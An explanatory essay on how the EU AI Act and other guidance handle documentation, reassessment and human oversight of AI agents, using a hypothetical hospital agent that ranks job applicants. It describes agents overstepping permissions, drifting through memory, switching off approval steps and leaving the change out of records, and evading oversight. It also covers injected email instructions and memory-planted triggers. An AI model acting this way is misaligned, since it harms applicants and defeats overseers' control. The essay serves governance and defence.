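The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models combines the two lists in a Model Documentation Form, which marks which items are for authorities and which are for vendors. Under intended uses, a developer can list either the uses it intends, such as translation, programming and customer support, or the uses it restricts or prohibits. The office agent's vendor would learn little about ranking nurses from either answer.

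Article 53 requires the documents for vendors to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act doesn't define a good understanding, and the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results, error rates or known failures, so a developer could complete the list and still tell the vendor almost nothing about what the model does badly.

Whether a vendor has a good understanding of the model also depends on what the vendor is building. A company that makes an assistant that takes meeting minutes may need to know only that the model sometimes confuses speakers, but one that wants to rank job applicants needs error rates by sex, age and country of training. The model's developer writes one document for both companies and may not know about either product.

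A vague standard has some merit, because lawmakers could not have foreseen in 2024 which limitations would matter for agents in 2026. A fixed list might have required plenty of detail on toxic language and nothing on hidden instructions in emails. Developers that sign the code also promise to give vendors any further information they request and need to understand the model. This promise is probably the most useful part of the arrangement, provided the vendor knows what to ask and the developer has run the relevant tests.

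Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless their models are among the most advanced. A vendor that builds on an exempt model has to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish, which is often just a model card on Hugging Face.

Neither set of documents is for the hospital. If the agent is high-risk, the hospital will at least get the vendor's instructions for use. If careful wording has kept the agent out of that category, the Act doesn't require the vendor to tell the hospital about the agent's limitations, so the hospital would have to ask for this information in the contract.

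Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model developers, vendors and deployers, and that disclosure duties don't adequately solve the problem of divided responsibility. One reason is that these documents mostly go from developer to customer. The hospital knows that its managers use the agent to rank applicants, but the vendor may not, and the developer almost certainly doesn't. The developer could test for this use only if somebody passed that information back.

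### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examines what companies disclose about 30 agents already on sale, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to plan its own work, use tools and change things outside the conversation with little supervision. It also had to be general-purpose, ready to use without programming, and either popular or made by a major company. The 30 include ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

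Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each product from public information, and a second person reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct the drafts, but Staufer and colleagues received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Of the 1,350 fields, 227 (17%) were empty. In the eight fields on safety and evaluation, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with 8% across all the other fields. Business platforms, the group closest to the hospital's agent, had the highest share of empty safety fields at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products.

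| Information | Products with none published, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Tests by third parties | 23 |
| Whether the agent discloses by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| The company's AI safety framework | 10 |
| Technical guardrails | 9 |
| Compliance with security or management standards | 5 |

Companies were most open about standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages information security. A hospital should want those certificates, but they are not evidence that the agent handles job applications well.

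An empty field doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, since it may share results privately with large customers. The index is a snapshot from 31 December 2025, and some companies may have published more since. But a small hospital choosing a product usually has only the public information.

Staufer and colleagues report that only four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The correct number may be lower, because a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also isn't listed under that name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website.

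Claude Code is the only product in the index with information in all eight safety fields, but its evaluation entries come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on. That card has a section on the misuse of agents. However, Claude Code's users can choose any Claude model, so the card may not describe the one they are using.

A company can be very open about its models and still document its agent poorly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, gave IBM 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. The average was about 41. In the same month, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop IBM's agent product, watsonx Orchestrate, while it was running.

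Often no single company can fully document an agent. OpenAI comes close with ChatGPT Agent, because it develops the model, builds the software around it and runs the service. HubSpot, a business software company, runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and customers configure them from templates, so neither HubSpot nor its customers can see the whole product. Nine of the 13 business platforms also let customers choose between models, so one product may need several descriptions.

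Nearly all 30 products rely mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, apart from those from Chinese developers that have their own models. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can therefore concentrate on a handful of models, but warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documents that cover only the model may get false assurance.

### Documents that describe a deployment

Several researchers now propose documenting the agent as a customer has set it up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would attach a separate record to each deployment, because the customer's configuration determines what the agent can reach and do. Combined with similar proposals, the record for the first hospital's agent might look like this:

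- Model: its name and version, and those of any other model the agent uses.
- Instructions: the vendor's standing instructions and anything the hospital has added.
- Tools and data: the ward mailbox, the shared calendar and the document store.
- Permissions: may read mail and write drafts, may not send mail, and has no access to personnel records.
- Memory: none between conversations.
- Approvals: a member of staff confirms every calendar change that affects another ward.
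- Other agents: none may give it instructions.
- People affected: staff, patients and job applicants.
- Owner: the head of administration, who confirmed these settings on a stated date.

The second hospital's record would differ from the first in its permissions and memory, the two things that led to the applicants' rejection. A personnel officer could see the danger by comparing the two records, without knowing anything about language models.

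The entries on memory, approvals and other agents follow *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed inventory of what an agent has the authority to do. The list of people affected comes from the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) asked for "agent cards" that would also state how independently the agent works. They wanted evidence that the agent has least privilege, meaning only the access its job requires. Without that limit, an agent may inherit all the access of the employee who uses it.

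An agent's harness is the software that connects the model to tools and controls what it may do. A record of the harness's settings would quickly go out of date if someone had to maintain it by hand, so *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends generating it from the actual settings where possible. But an agent that can change its own settings could switch off an approval step and leave the change out of the record. The paper therefore recommends recording changes at the point where they take effect and checking them against settings observed by something other than the agent.

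*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes adding software-readable rules. It argues that model cards and system cards describe how developers trained or tested a system, but don't set out how it must behave in operation. A rule for the hospital might be that the agent must not rank job applicants. The ward manager wouldn't need to have read the manual, as long as the harness could recognise her request and refuse it.

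None of these entries would show how well the agent ranks nurses. To learn that, the hospital would need test results from the same configuration, which take far more work to produce than a list of permissions. A vendor could do some of this work once for all its customers, since *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* allows shared assessments as evidence. Each deployment would still need its own record, because its tools and settings can interact in ways that change what the agent does and how it fails.

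## Approval at one point in time

A deployment record describes an agent only as it was on the day somebody confirmed its settings, and approval under the AI Act has the same limit. The vendor of a high-risk system assesses it before sale, and the assessment stands until a change is big enough to require a new one. The nurse classifier changes when its vendor retrains it, perhaps once a year, but the office agent may rank applicants differently next week because of a note it saved today.

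Suppose the agent's vendor kept the brochure that offers help with "whatever your staff need". Ranking applicants is then part of the intended purpose, which makes the agent high-risk. The vendor finishes its assessment in March 2028, a few months after the duties start, and the hospital is still using the agent in October.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change, after a system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. A provider that foresees more changes at the start will therefore have fewer reassessments later. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes this as a strategic choice for providers. The think-tank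 paper is part of a series to which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current customer will use the modified system. Assessment by an outside body, when a product needs one, can be slow. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, says it takes 6 to 12 months on average for medical devices and is now reaching 18. Model developers release new versions every few months.

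The concept comes from general product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product rules, contains a test for software, which Nannini and colleagues summarise. A software update creates a new product if it meets all three conditions:

- The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
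- Somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

An update that stops the nurse classifier from crashing on long CVs doesn't meet the second condition. An update that also scores applicants' video interviews probably meets all three, since it adds a function, may penalise people for their accents, and reaches customers on a known date. CERRE gives harder cases. A company might retrain its hiring tool on the past year's applications, use it for all jobs instead of just entry-level ones, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data.

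The Blue Guide doesn't require a provider to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect, even if the change is a substantial modification. This saves the provider of a classifier a lot of work, but the provider of an agent can't easily rely on it after replacing the model, because a new model could affect almost anything the agent does.

Nannini and colleagues object that the Blue Guide test suits firmware updates and separate patches, whereas an agent can change continuously. They also find it unclear whether a product counts as made available again when the same installation starts to behave differently. Article 43(4) largely resolves the second problem, because it applies whether or not the provider distributes the system again. But somebody still has to notice the change and compare the agent with what the vendor assessed.

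### Changes approved in advance

American medical device law handles planned changes well. Since 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

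For example, the plan for a classifier that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays might allow the maker to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The retrained classifier would still have to find at least 92% of pneumonia cases in a test set from that scanner and wrongly flag at most 12% of healthy patients. The FDA can approve this change in advance because it knows what will change, how the maker will test it and what result counts as a pass.

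The AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. A classifier that its vendor retrains once a year may not "continue to learn" in this sense, since Recital 128 refers to systems that adapt automatically. But the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so the result is probably the same.

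The nurse classifier's vendor could therefore plan to retrain it every January and release the new version only if it agrees with the hiring panel on at least 88% of test CVs and no group's agreement rate falls by more than three points. This works because the task, the input and the kind of correct answer stay the same, so one test can compare every version. The vendor needs enough CVs from each group, because in a fresh sample of 200 nurses who trained abroad, chance alone can move an agreement rate of 82% by about five points either way. The vendor would need more than 600 such nurses to reduce that margin to three points.

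The FDA reviews the American plans, but the vendor of a European recruitment system approves its own, so nobody outside the company checks before sale whether the plan is too permissive. In July 2026, the European Union added "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies for which outside assessors can seek designation, but vendors of recruitment agents don't have to use one.

A plan can also work as intended for one product and cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score may now indicate a different level of risk than it did when the ward system was tested, so the ward system may raise alarms too late even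 though nobody has changed it. An office agent that reads the output of other software could have this problem with every tool it uses.

### Three kinds of change in the hospital's agent

Nannini and colleagues distinguish between adaptation that the provider foresaw, continued training, and drift.

Foreseen adaptation includes choosing a tool from a documented list, looking up documents before answering, and learning from what the user said earlier in the same session. The hospital's agent might fetch the recruitment policy before it ranks the applicants, then reorder them when the ward manager mentions that she needs people for night shifts. None of this alters the model. The vendor's approval covers this behaviour if the vendor foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

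A vendor can easily list ten tools in its documentation, but it can't test every sequence in which the agent might use them. The vendor could foresee all of these sequences on paper by writing "the agent may combine any of these tools", but that would provide no evidence about how the agent behaves in any of them. The documents that the agent looks up can also change. If the personnel department rewrites its policy to favour applicants who own a car, the rankings will change even though the software stays the same. A careful vendor would test the agent with several policies, including a bad one.

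Continued training changes the model itself. Suppose the vendor retrains the agent's model every month on managers' corrections to its work. Nannini and colleagues say this may count as a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. For rankings, the vendor could write almost the same plan as for the classifier and use the same 1,000 CVs. But corrections to minutes and letters may also affect how the model ranks people, so the vendor would need a test and a pass mark for every kind of work.

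In their view, the provider also has to document how human oversight affects the learning. If a manager approves rankings without reading them, and the vendor trains the agent on her approvals, the agent will learn to produce more rankings like those.

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what a deployed system does, without a discrete update. Nannini and colleagues trace it to memory that persists between sessions, unexpected uses of tools, new combinations of tools that extend what the agent does, and strategies that get around oversight.

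Suppose the hospital's agent saves short notes about its users' preferences. In April, a manager complains that a new graduate needed too much supervision. In June, another says she prefers people who have worked on a ward before. By October the agent has 300 such notes, and it puts recent graduates near the bottom of every list. Each note was ordinary, and the vendor's version number hasn't changed since March.

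New combinations of tools can be just as hard to spot. The agent has access to the staff rota for booking meetings and to the mailbox for finding applications. When one of the hospital's nurses applies for a senior post, the agent checks the rota, finds eleven days of sick leave and marks her down. The vendor assessed both tools and the hospital granted both permissions, but nobody assessed the use of sickness records in hiring.

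Both changes could well be substantial modifications, because nobody foresaw them and they affect how fairly the agent treats applicants. But nobody decided to make them, so it wasn't obvious when the vendor should have reassessed the agent.

The problem is worse if the vendor sold the agent only for taking minutes and managing diaries, because there would then be no conformity assessment to compare its behaviour with. CERRE adds that an agent might start doing high-risk work on its own as part of a broader task. The Act's rule on changes of purpose fits this case badly because it presupposes that somebody chose the new purpose.

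### Whether a drifting agent can comply

The claim by Nannini and colleagues that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act rests on roughly this reasoning:

1. The provider must be able to show that the agent meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.
2. Its evidence comes from the conformity assessment, which covers only behaviour within certain limits.
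3. If drift is untraceable, the provider can't tell whether the agent is still within those limits.
4. The provider therefore can't show that the agent meets the requirements.

The word "currently" is out of date because the EU has postponed the requirements, which Nannini and colleagues described in April 2026 as already binding. The argument is therefore about what vendors will be allowed to sell once the requirements apply.

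A more serious objection is that this argument would also rule out the nurse classifier. No vendor can show that its product is within the assessed limits at every moment. The classifier may become less accurate as nursing degrees change or applicants start to write their CVs with AI, and its vendor won't know until somebody checks. But the Act doesn't require certainty. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk if the provider judges it acceptable.

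The classifier's vendor can test the version the hospital is running at any time, by giving it 200 recent CVs with known panel ratings, and have the result the same day. The agent's vendor can't do this if nobody has saved the agent's memory, because a test copy without the 300 notes in it may behave quite differently. The missing record is also a design fault from the day of sale, since the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that allow the provider to monitor them.

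Read this way, the conclusion is right but fairly narrow. A vendor that can't find out whether its agent complies can't show that it does, almost by definition. An agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and no memory between sessions would mostly avoid the problem.

Nannini and colleagues go further in their notes, claiming that a provider can comply only if its software assigns every proposed action to a level of oversight and records the human decision. That seems too strict, because the Act's oversight article allows measures to vary with the system's risk, autonomy and context. They also claim that nobody has yet published adequate tools for evaluating drift in groups of agents, which, if true, would extend the conclusion to many more products. But they cite a study in which Rath measured several kinds of drift in such groups and found that it did not progress steadily. Measurement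 therefore seems possible, though at an early stage.

### Telling drift from chance

They propose treating the agent's memory, tools and rules as versions of a product. The provider would save them at set intervals, keep logs, and monitor the agent's behaviour against the original assessment. If the behaviour moved beyond a set threshold, the provider would reassess the agent and follow a written procedure to decide whether the change was a substantial modification.

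In October, for example, the vendor could load the March memory into one copy of the agent and the October memory into another, then have each copy rank the same 100 old applications five times. Suppose two runs with the same memory share seven of their top eight names on average, but a March run and an October run share only four. The agent has drifted, because its rankings differ much more between months than between repeated runs. If repeated runs with the same memory also shared only four names, the vendor couldn't tell drift from ordinary variation.

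Any threshold has to balance false alarms against missed changes. Suppose the agent failed at 5% of tasks in the original assessment. The vendor has people check 100 random tasks a month and investigates if they find ten or more failures. If the failure rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is 2.8% each month, or about 29% over a year. If the failure rate has doubled to 10%, the vendor has only a 55% chance of noticing in a given month, and a 91% chance over three months. Checking more tasks would improve both figures.

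Small changes can also add up without any one of them crossing a threshold. If the vendor allows each update to lower the agreement rate by up to two points from the previous version, six updates could take it from 90% to 78%. A comparison with the original assessment would catch this. CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra work for providers.

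Even with a saved version, the vendor can't rerun the March agent if the model's developer has since withdrawn the March model. Data protection law may also require the vendor to delete the notes it needs to reconstruct a ranking. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority expects strict retention periods for agents' memories and technical support for people's right to have their data erased.

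An attacker can also plant an instruction in the agent's memory that takes effect only in certain circumstances, such as when a particular applicant's name appears. A monthly test would probably miss it.

### A new model that the hospital did not choose

Hospitals usually have no say when a vendor replaces the model underneath an agent. A ward manager may find that the agent ranks people differently without knowing why. In one case in CERRE's paper, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model in a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's predictive accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it.

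According to the European Commission, changes such as a new operating system or software architecture may require a new assessment. If so, an unplanned replacement of the model usually should too, because the model performs most of the agent's tasks. Even a better model can cause a compliance problem. If agreement with the panel rises from 90% to 93% overall but falls from 82% to 76% for nurses who trained abroad, the vendor has a new possible bias to assess.

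The vendor could plan for model replacements in advance, as the maker of the X-ray classifier does for new scanners. But it can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can only specify the test that a new model has to pass. The plan is therefore only as good as the test's coverage of the agent's work.

Before switching everyone over, the vendor may want to try the new model on one customer in ten. CERRE explains that regulators could see this either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows high-risk systems to be tested in real-world conditions, but it requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, who here would be the forty applicants.

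Sometimes the vendor doesn't choose the new model either, because the developer updates or withdraws the old one. The European Union's July 2026 amendments help a little by adding suppliers of AI models to the companies that must sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system about information, technical access and other assistance. A vendor could use this agreement to secure advance notice of a change and a few months in which both the old and new models are available. But the amended text doesn't specify either, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little about how companies should tell each other about modifications.

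The hospital isn't responsible for the new assessment, since it didn't make the change. The Act doesn't give the hospital a clear right to keep the old model, so it would have to negotiate for notice, test results for both versions and a chance to postpone the switch.

### One third of the original compute

A vendor that retrains someone else's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new model, with a model developer's documentation duties. According to CERRE, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is a modification that takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

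Very few vendors will come near it. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. The vendor trains it further on 10,000 hospital letters of 500 tokens (word fragments) each, or 5 million tokens in total. A common rule of thumb is six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With 100 billion parameters, that comes to:

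6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is one ten-millionth of the original training, and more than three million times too little to reach the threshold.

A vendor can calculate the threshold, and it spares small companies from documenting a model that they barely changed. If a vendor exceeds it, its duties as a model provider cover only the modification. But training compute is a poor guide to behaviour, because a short round of training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Adding a tool, a new instruction or a memory uses no training compute, so the hospital's agent could change completely without bringing the vendor any closer to the threshold.

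However, the threshold applies only to the model. If training on the vendor's 10,000 letters changes how the agent ranks nurses, that can still be a substantial modification of the agent, even if the training used little computing power.

### Risk management and monitoring after release

The AI Act requires both an assessment before sale and a risk management process that runs through a high-risk system's whole life, which the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, evaluate those that may arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any that monitoring reveals, and take measures against them. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

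This process suits agents better than a single approval does. If monitoring showed that the hospital's agent was marking down recent graduates, the vendor would have to deal with that risk even if nobody could say when the drift began or whether it was a substantial modification. One clause requires measures only for the known and foreseeable risks of intended use, but this should matter little in practice, because a risk that monitoring has revealed is known by the next review.

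More importantly, Article 9(3) limits the process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by giving adequate technical information. The vendor can't change the hospital's staffing, for example, so it could argue that its risk management needn't cover a manager who has no time to read applications. It might say the same about a payroll firm's agent that sends misleading messages to the vendor's agent.

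That argument would work less often than it first appears, because the vendor can design the agent to limit what it remembers, keep sickness records out of its rankings, and treat messages from other agents with caution. Article 9(5) also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, so they can't rely on a warning alone when a technical fix is available. The limit matters most for risks that arise from how several companies' products work together, because each vendor controls only its own product.

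Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The maker of the surgical hospital's ward alarm would therefore have a reason to watch for changes in the risk scores the alarm receives. But much of the data has to come from customers. The office agent's vendor won't learn that recent graduates are at the bottom of every list unless the hospital shares its rankings or checks them itself.

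The original Act would have required the Commission to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. In July 2026, the European Union replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. That leaves vendors of recruitment systems three months to use the guidance before their duties start. A vendor can now adapt its plan to an agent's memory and tools, which a standard form might have ignored. But the vendor can also choose to monitor only how often the agent crashes, leaving the hospital to find out about the rankings on its own.

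## Human review and limits on actions

If the vendor monitors only crashes, the hospital depends on the recruiter who reads the nurse classifier's rankings to notice a bad one. She has one list to check and one decision to make. At five minutes per CV, forty applicants take her 200 minutes. The office agent's reviewer has far more to check, and the agent may already have acted by the time she looks.

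### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
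- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the article doesn't specify how many reviewers are needed or what share of outputs they must check.

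The classifier's vendor can meet these requirements with a clear screen, good instructions and a recruiter who is free to ignore the score. The office agent's vendor will struggle with the last two items. Nobody can reverse an email that an applicant has already read. If the ward manager presses stop when the agent has sent twelve of thirty-two rejections, twenty people will have heard nothing, and she will have to work out which ones before she can safely go on.

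Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely independently of people. This criticism is fair if oversight means following every step, but Article 14 asks for proportionate measures, so a vendor could reasonably read it as requiring human review only at important steps. This works if somebody can identify those steps in advance and the reviewer is still paying attention when they occur.

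### Four hundred actions a day

In a hypothetical example, the agent in one hospital department takes 400 actions each working day, such as opening a message, filing an attachment or moving a meeting. Checking each action for thirty seconds takes 200 minutes a day. The recruiter needs the same time to review forty CVs, but doesn't do so every day. If the agent saves the department three hours of work a day, the hospital loses twenty minutes a day by using it. Twenty such departments would need more than eight full-time reviewers.

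Most of these actions are easy to undo. If only twenty a day are hard to undo, a reviewer could spend two minutes on each of those, and the department would still save 140 minutes a day.

How well human review works depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, it attempts an irreversible mistake about once every five working days. A reviewer who catches 80% of these mistakes lets one through every 25 working days, while a reviewer who catches 20% lets one through about every six.

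Reviewers probably get worse as approval requests pile up. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, compares the problem to an attack on login systems in which criminals send a user repeated login prompts until she taps "approve". When an agent asks for permission too often, people learn to click "allow" just to keep working. The post gives no figures on how quickly this happens.

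The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. Very quick answers or very few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them.

A low rejection rate is hard to interpret, though, because a good agent also gives reviewers little to reject. If the agent gets 1% of its requests wrong and makes twenty a day, even a perfect reviewer would approve everything on about four days in five (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Over twenty working days, the chance of having nothing to reject falls to about 2%. A month without a rejection is therefore suspicious, but only if the hospital knows the agent's error rate. The hospital could learn more by planting a few bad requests, such as an invitation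 addressed to the wrong applicant, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

She also needs to know the work well enough to judge it. The agent's own explanation may not help much, since IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its actions. If harm comes from a series of small edits, as in the tests by Bisconti and colleagues, each request may look fine on its own.

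### Before, after or during

A person should approve an action in advance if a mistake would be serious and irreversible. IMDA's examples include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also lists final decisions in fields such as healthcare, and actions that are unusual for the agent, such as opening a database unrelated to its task. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers write down a reason before they approve or reject, which at least makes it harder to decide without thinking.

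X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's collection of case studies, keeps people in charge of shortlists and final selections, and trains recruiters to expect the agent to make mistakes about unusual careers. The ward manager would need the same checkpoint before any invitations went out. But the case study doesn't report how often recruiters disagree with the agent, so it is hard to know how much their approval adds.

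An approval can also become a standing permission. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, prompts the user before it runs a command on their computer, but the approval then lasts permanently for that project or command. Monitoring software prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. Permanent approval saves a lot of clicking, but after the first approval the user mostly relies on the monitor.

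Review after the fact is enough when somebody can still undo a mistake before it does harm. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests roughly on this basis:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer approves it |
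| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

The weak point is deciding which actions are reversible. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it regards them as fully reversible. But after an engineer withdraws someone's access, that person still knows what they read before the audit.

The risk of an action also depends on the setting. IMDA treats a wrongly scheduled meeting as easy to correct, but notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. The office agent uses the same calendar function for both, so the hospital can't classify "edit calendar" as safe in every case.

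Continuous monitoring, in which software watches the agent as it works, suits harm that builds up over many small actions. The software has to raise an alarm early enough for somebody to stop the agent. If the agent emails a rejection every two seconds and the manager needs a minute to react, thirty people will receive one before the agent is stopped. A limit of five emails a minute would reduce that number to five.

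Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose eight of the 8,000 daily actions in the hospital's twenty departments are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would get about 87 alerts a day, only seven of them real. They could easily tire of alerts, as they do of approval requests.

IMDA lists having a second agent monitor the first as an option. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the later version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent still gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish at the Wall Street Journal, even though it had a second AI agent as its "CEO". The models had also improved since the first version, so the experiment can't show how much the supervisor helped.

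Nannini and colleagues warn that agents may also evade oversight, so the hospital shouldn't let the agent decide when to ask a person. IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when nobody is available to approve them or when no approval policy covers them.

### An agent that can only read

The hospital can avoid much of this reviewing by limiting what the agent is able to do. Suppose it wants an agent that summarises mail. If it gave the agent full access to a mailbox and the instruction "Never send or delete anything", the agent would usually comply. But the model processes the instruction as text, just as it does the emails, and an email from a stranger can contain text that contradicts the instruction. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" safeguards of this kind.

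It is safer to enforce the limit in the software interface between the agent and the mailbox:

1. The ward manager approves read access to her mailbox.
2. The mail server issues a token, a digital pass that allows reading that mailbox for an hour.
3. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the server checks it before returning any messages.
4. If the agent tries to send or delete something, the server refuses, because the token doesn't allow it.

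The server blocks any action the agent isn't permitted to take, even if a malicious email has led the agent to attempt it. Nannini and colleagues also want limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that six national cybersecurity agencies called least privilege critical for agents in joint guidance in May 2026.

NIST points to existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, for issuing narrow, short-lived permissions. But for convenience, many people give the agent their own password or a long-lived key that grants far more access than the agent needs. NIST also warns that even a tightly limited agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access, so the hospital has to remove those first.

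With read access only, the agent is much closer to the classifier, because its summary has no effect until somebody relies on it. The vendor also has far less to test. In five steps, an agent with ten tools can call them in up to 100,000 different sequences, while an agent with two tools, such as one for searching mail and one for opening it, has only 32 (2⁵).

However, restricting the agent to read access doesn't limit what people use it for. The ward manager can still ask it to rank the forty applicants in her inbox, which requires only reading. The agent couldn't send the invitations, but the ranking would still be untested, and recruitment would still be a sensitive use under the Act. To prevent this, the hospital could collect applications in a separate system that the agent can't reach. A contract or a manual can also forbid the use, but the mail server can't enforce that rule, because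 the agent opens an application the same way whether to summarise it or to rank it.

Read access is also risky if an agent can search the web, because the agent could disclose an applicant's health problem by typing it into a search engine.

### What the hospital gives up

A read-only agent can summarise mail but can't fix diary clashes, which is part of what the hospital bought the agent for. Suppose half of the three hours the agent saves each day comes from reading and summarising, and half from taking actions. A read-only agent would save 90 minutes a day, while one that needs a person's approval for irreversible actions would save 140. For a mailbox full of patients' letters, it is probably worth losing those 50 minutes to avoid relying on a tired reviewer.

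Some of the loss from restricting agents is harder to measure. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents access to as much information as possible. When engineers plan an upgrade, the agents can warn them about a marketing campaign scheduled for the same day. An agent with access to only one mailbox would not notice the conflict. The company is much stricter with its public-facing agent, which can see only selected data, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent receives them.

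A company can usefully give an agent more than read-only access but less than full access. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, lets an agent run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which records the agent may use, the contribution rates and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. A cap on the total wouldn't by itself stop the agent from mixing up two people's pay, but it would stop a mistake from emptying the account.

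The hospital could similarly let the agent move only meetings among the ward's own staff and send mail only to internal addresses. The agent could then fix most diary clashes on its own, while invitations to outside applicants would still have to go through the manager. If the hospital keeps narrowing the limits, it will eventually have ordinary office automation with a language model attached. That may be fine, since IMDA acknowledges that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do.

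### Guidance from Singapore, Spain and the United States

Singapore launched IMDA's framework on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government's announcement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only observing. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. Version 1.5 added the advice on rejection rates and response times, and many of the case studies. The case studies make the advice unusually concrete, but they mostly describe companies' own products and rarely include failures.

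Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, starts from the personal data that an agent handles. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026) covers many of the same measures as IMDA's framework, including checkpoints for human intervention and reversible actions. Its other measures include approved services, hard limits on the number of steps, and the "four eyes" principle, under which a second person checks a decision. It names shifting all responsibility to the user or human supervisor as one of the threats. A hospital would do this if it gave one manager hundreds of approvals a day and blamed her for a mistake she missed.

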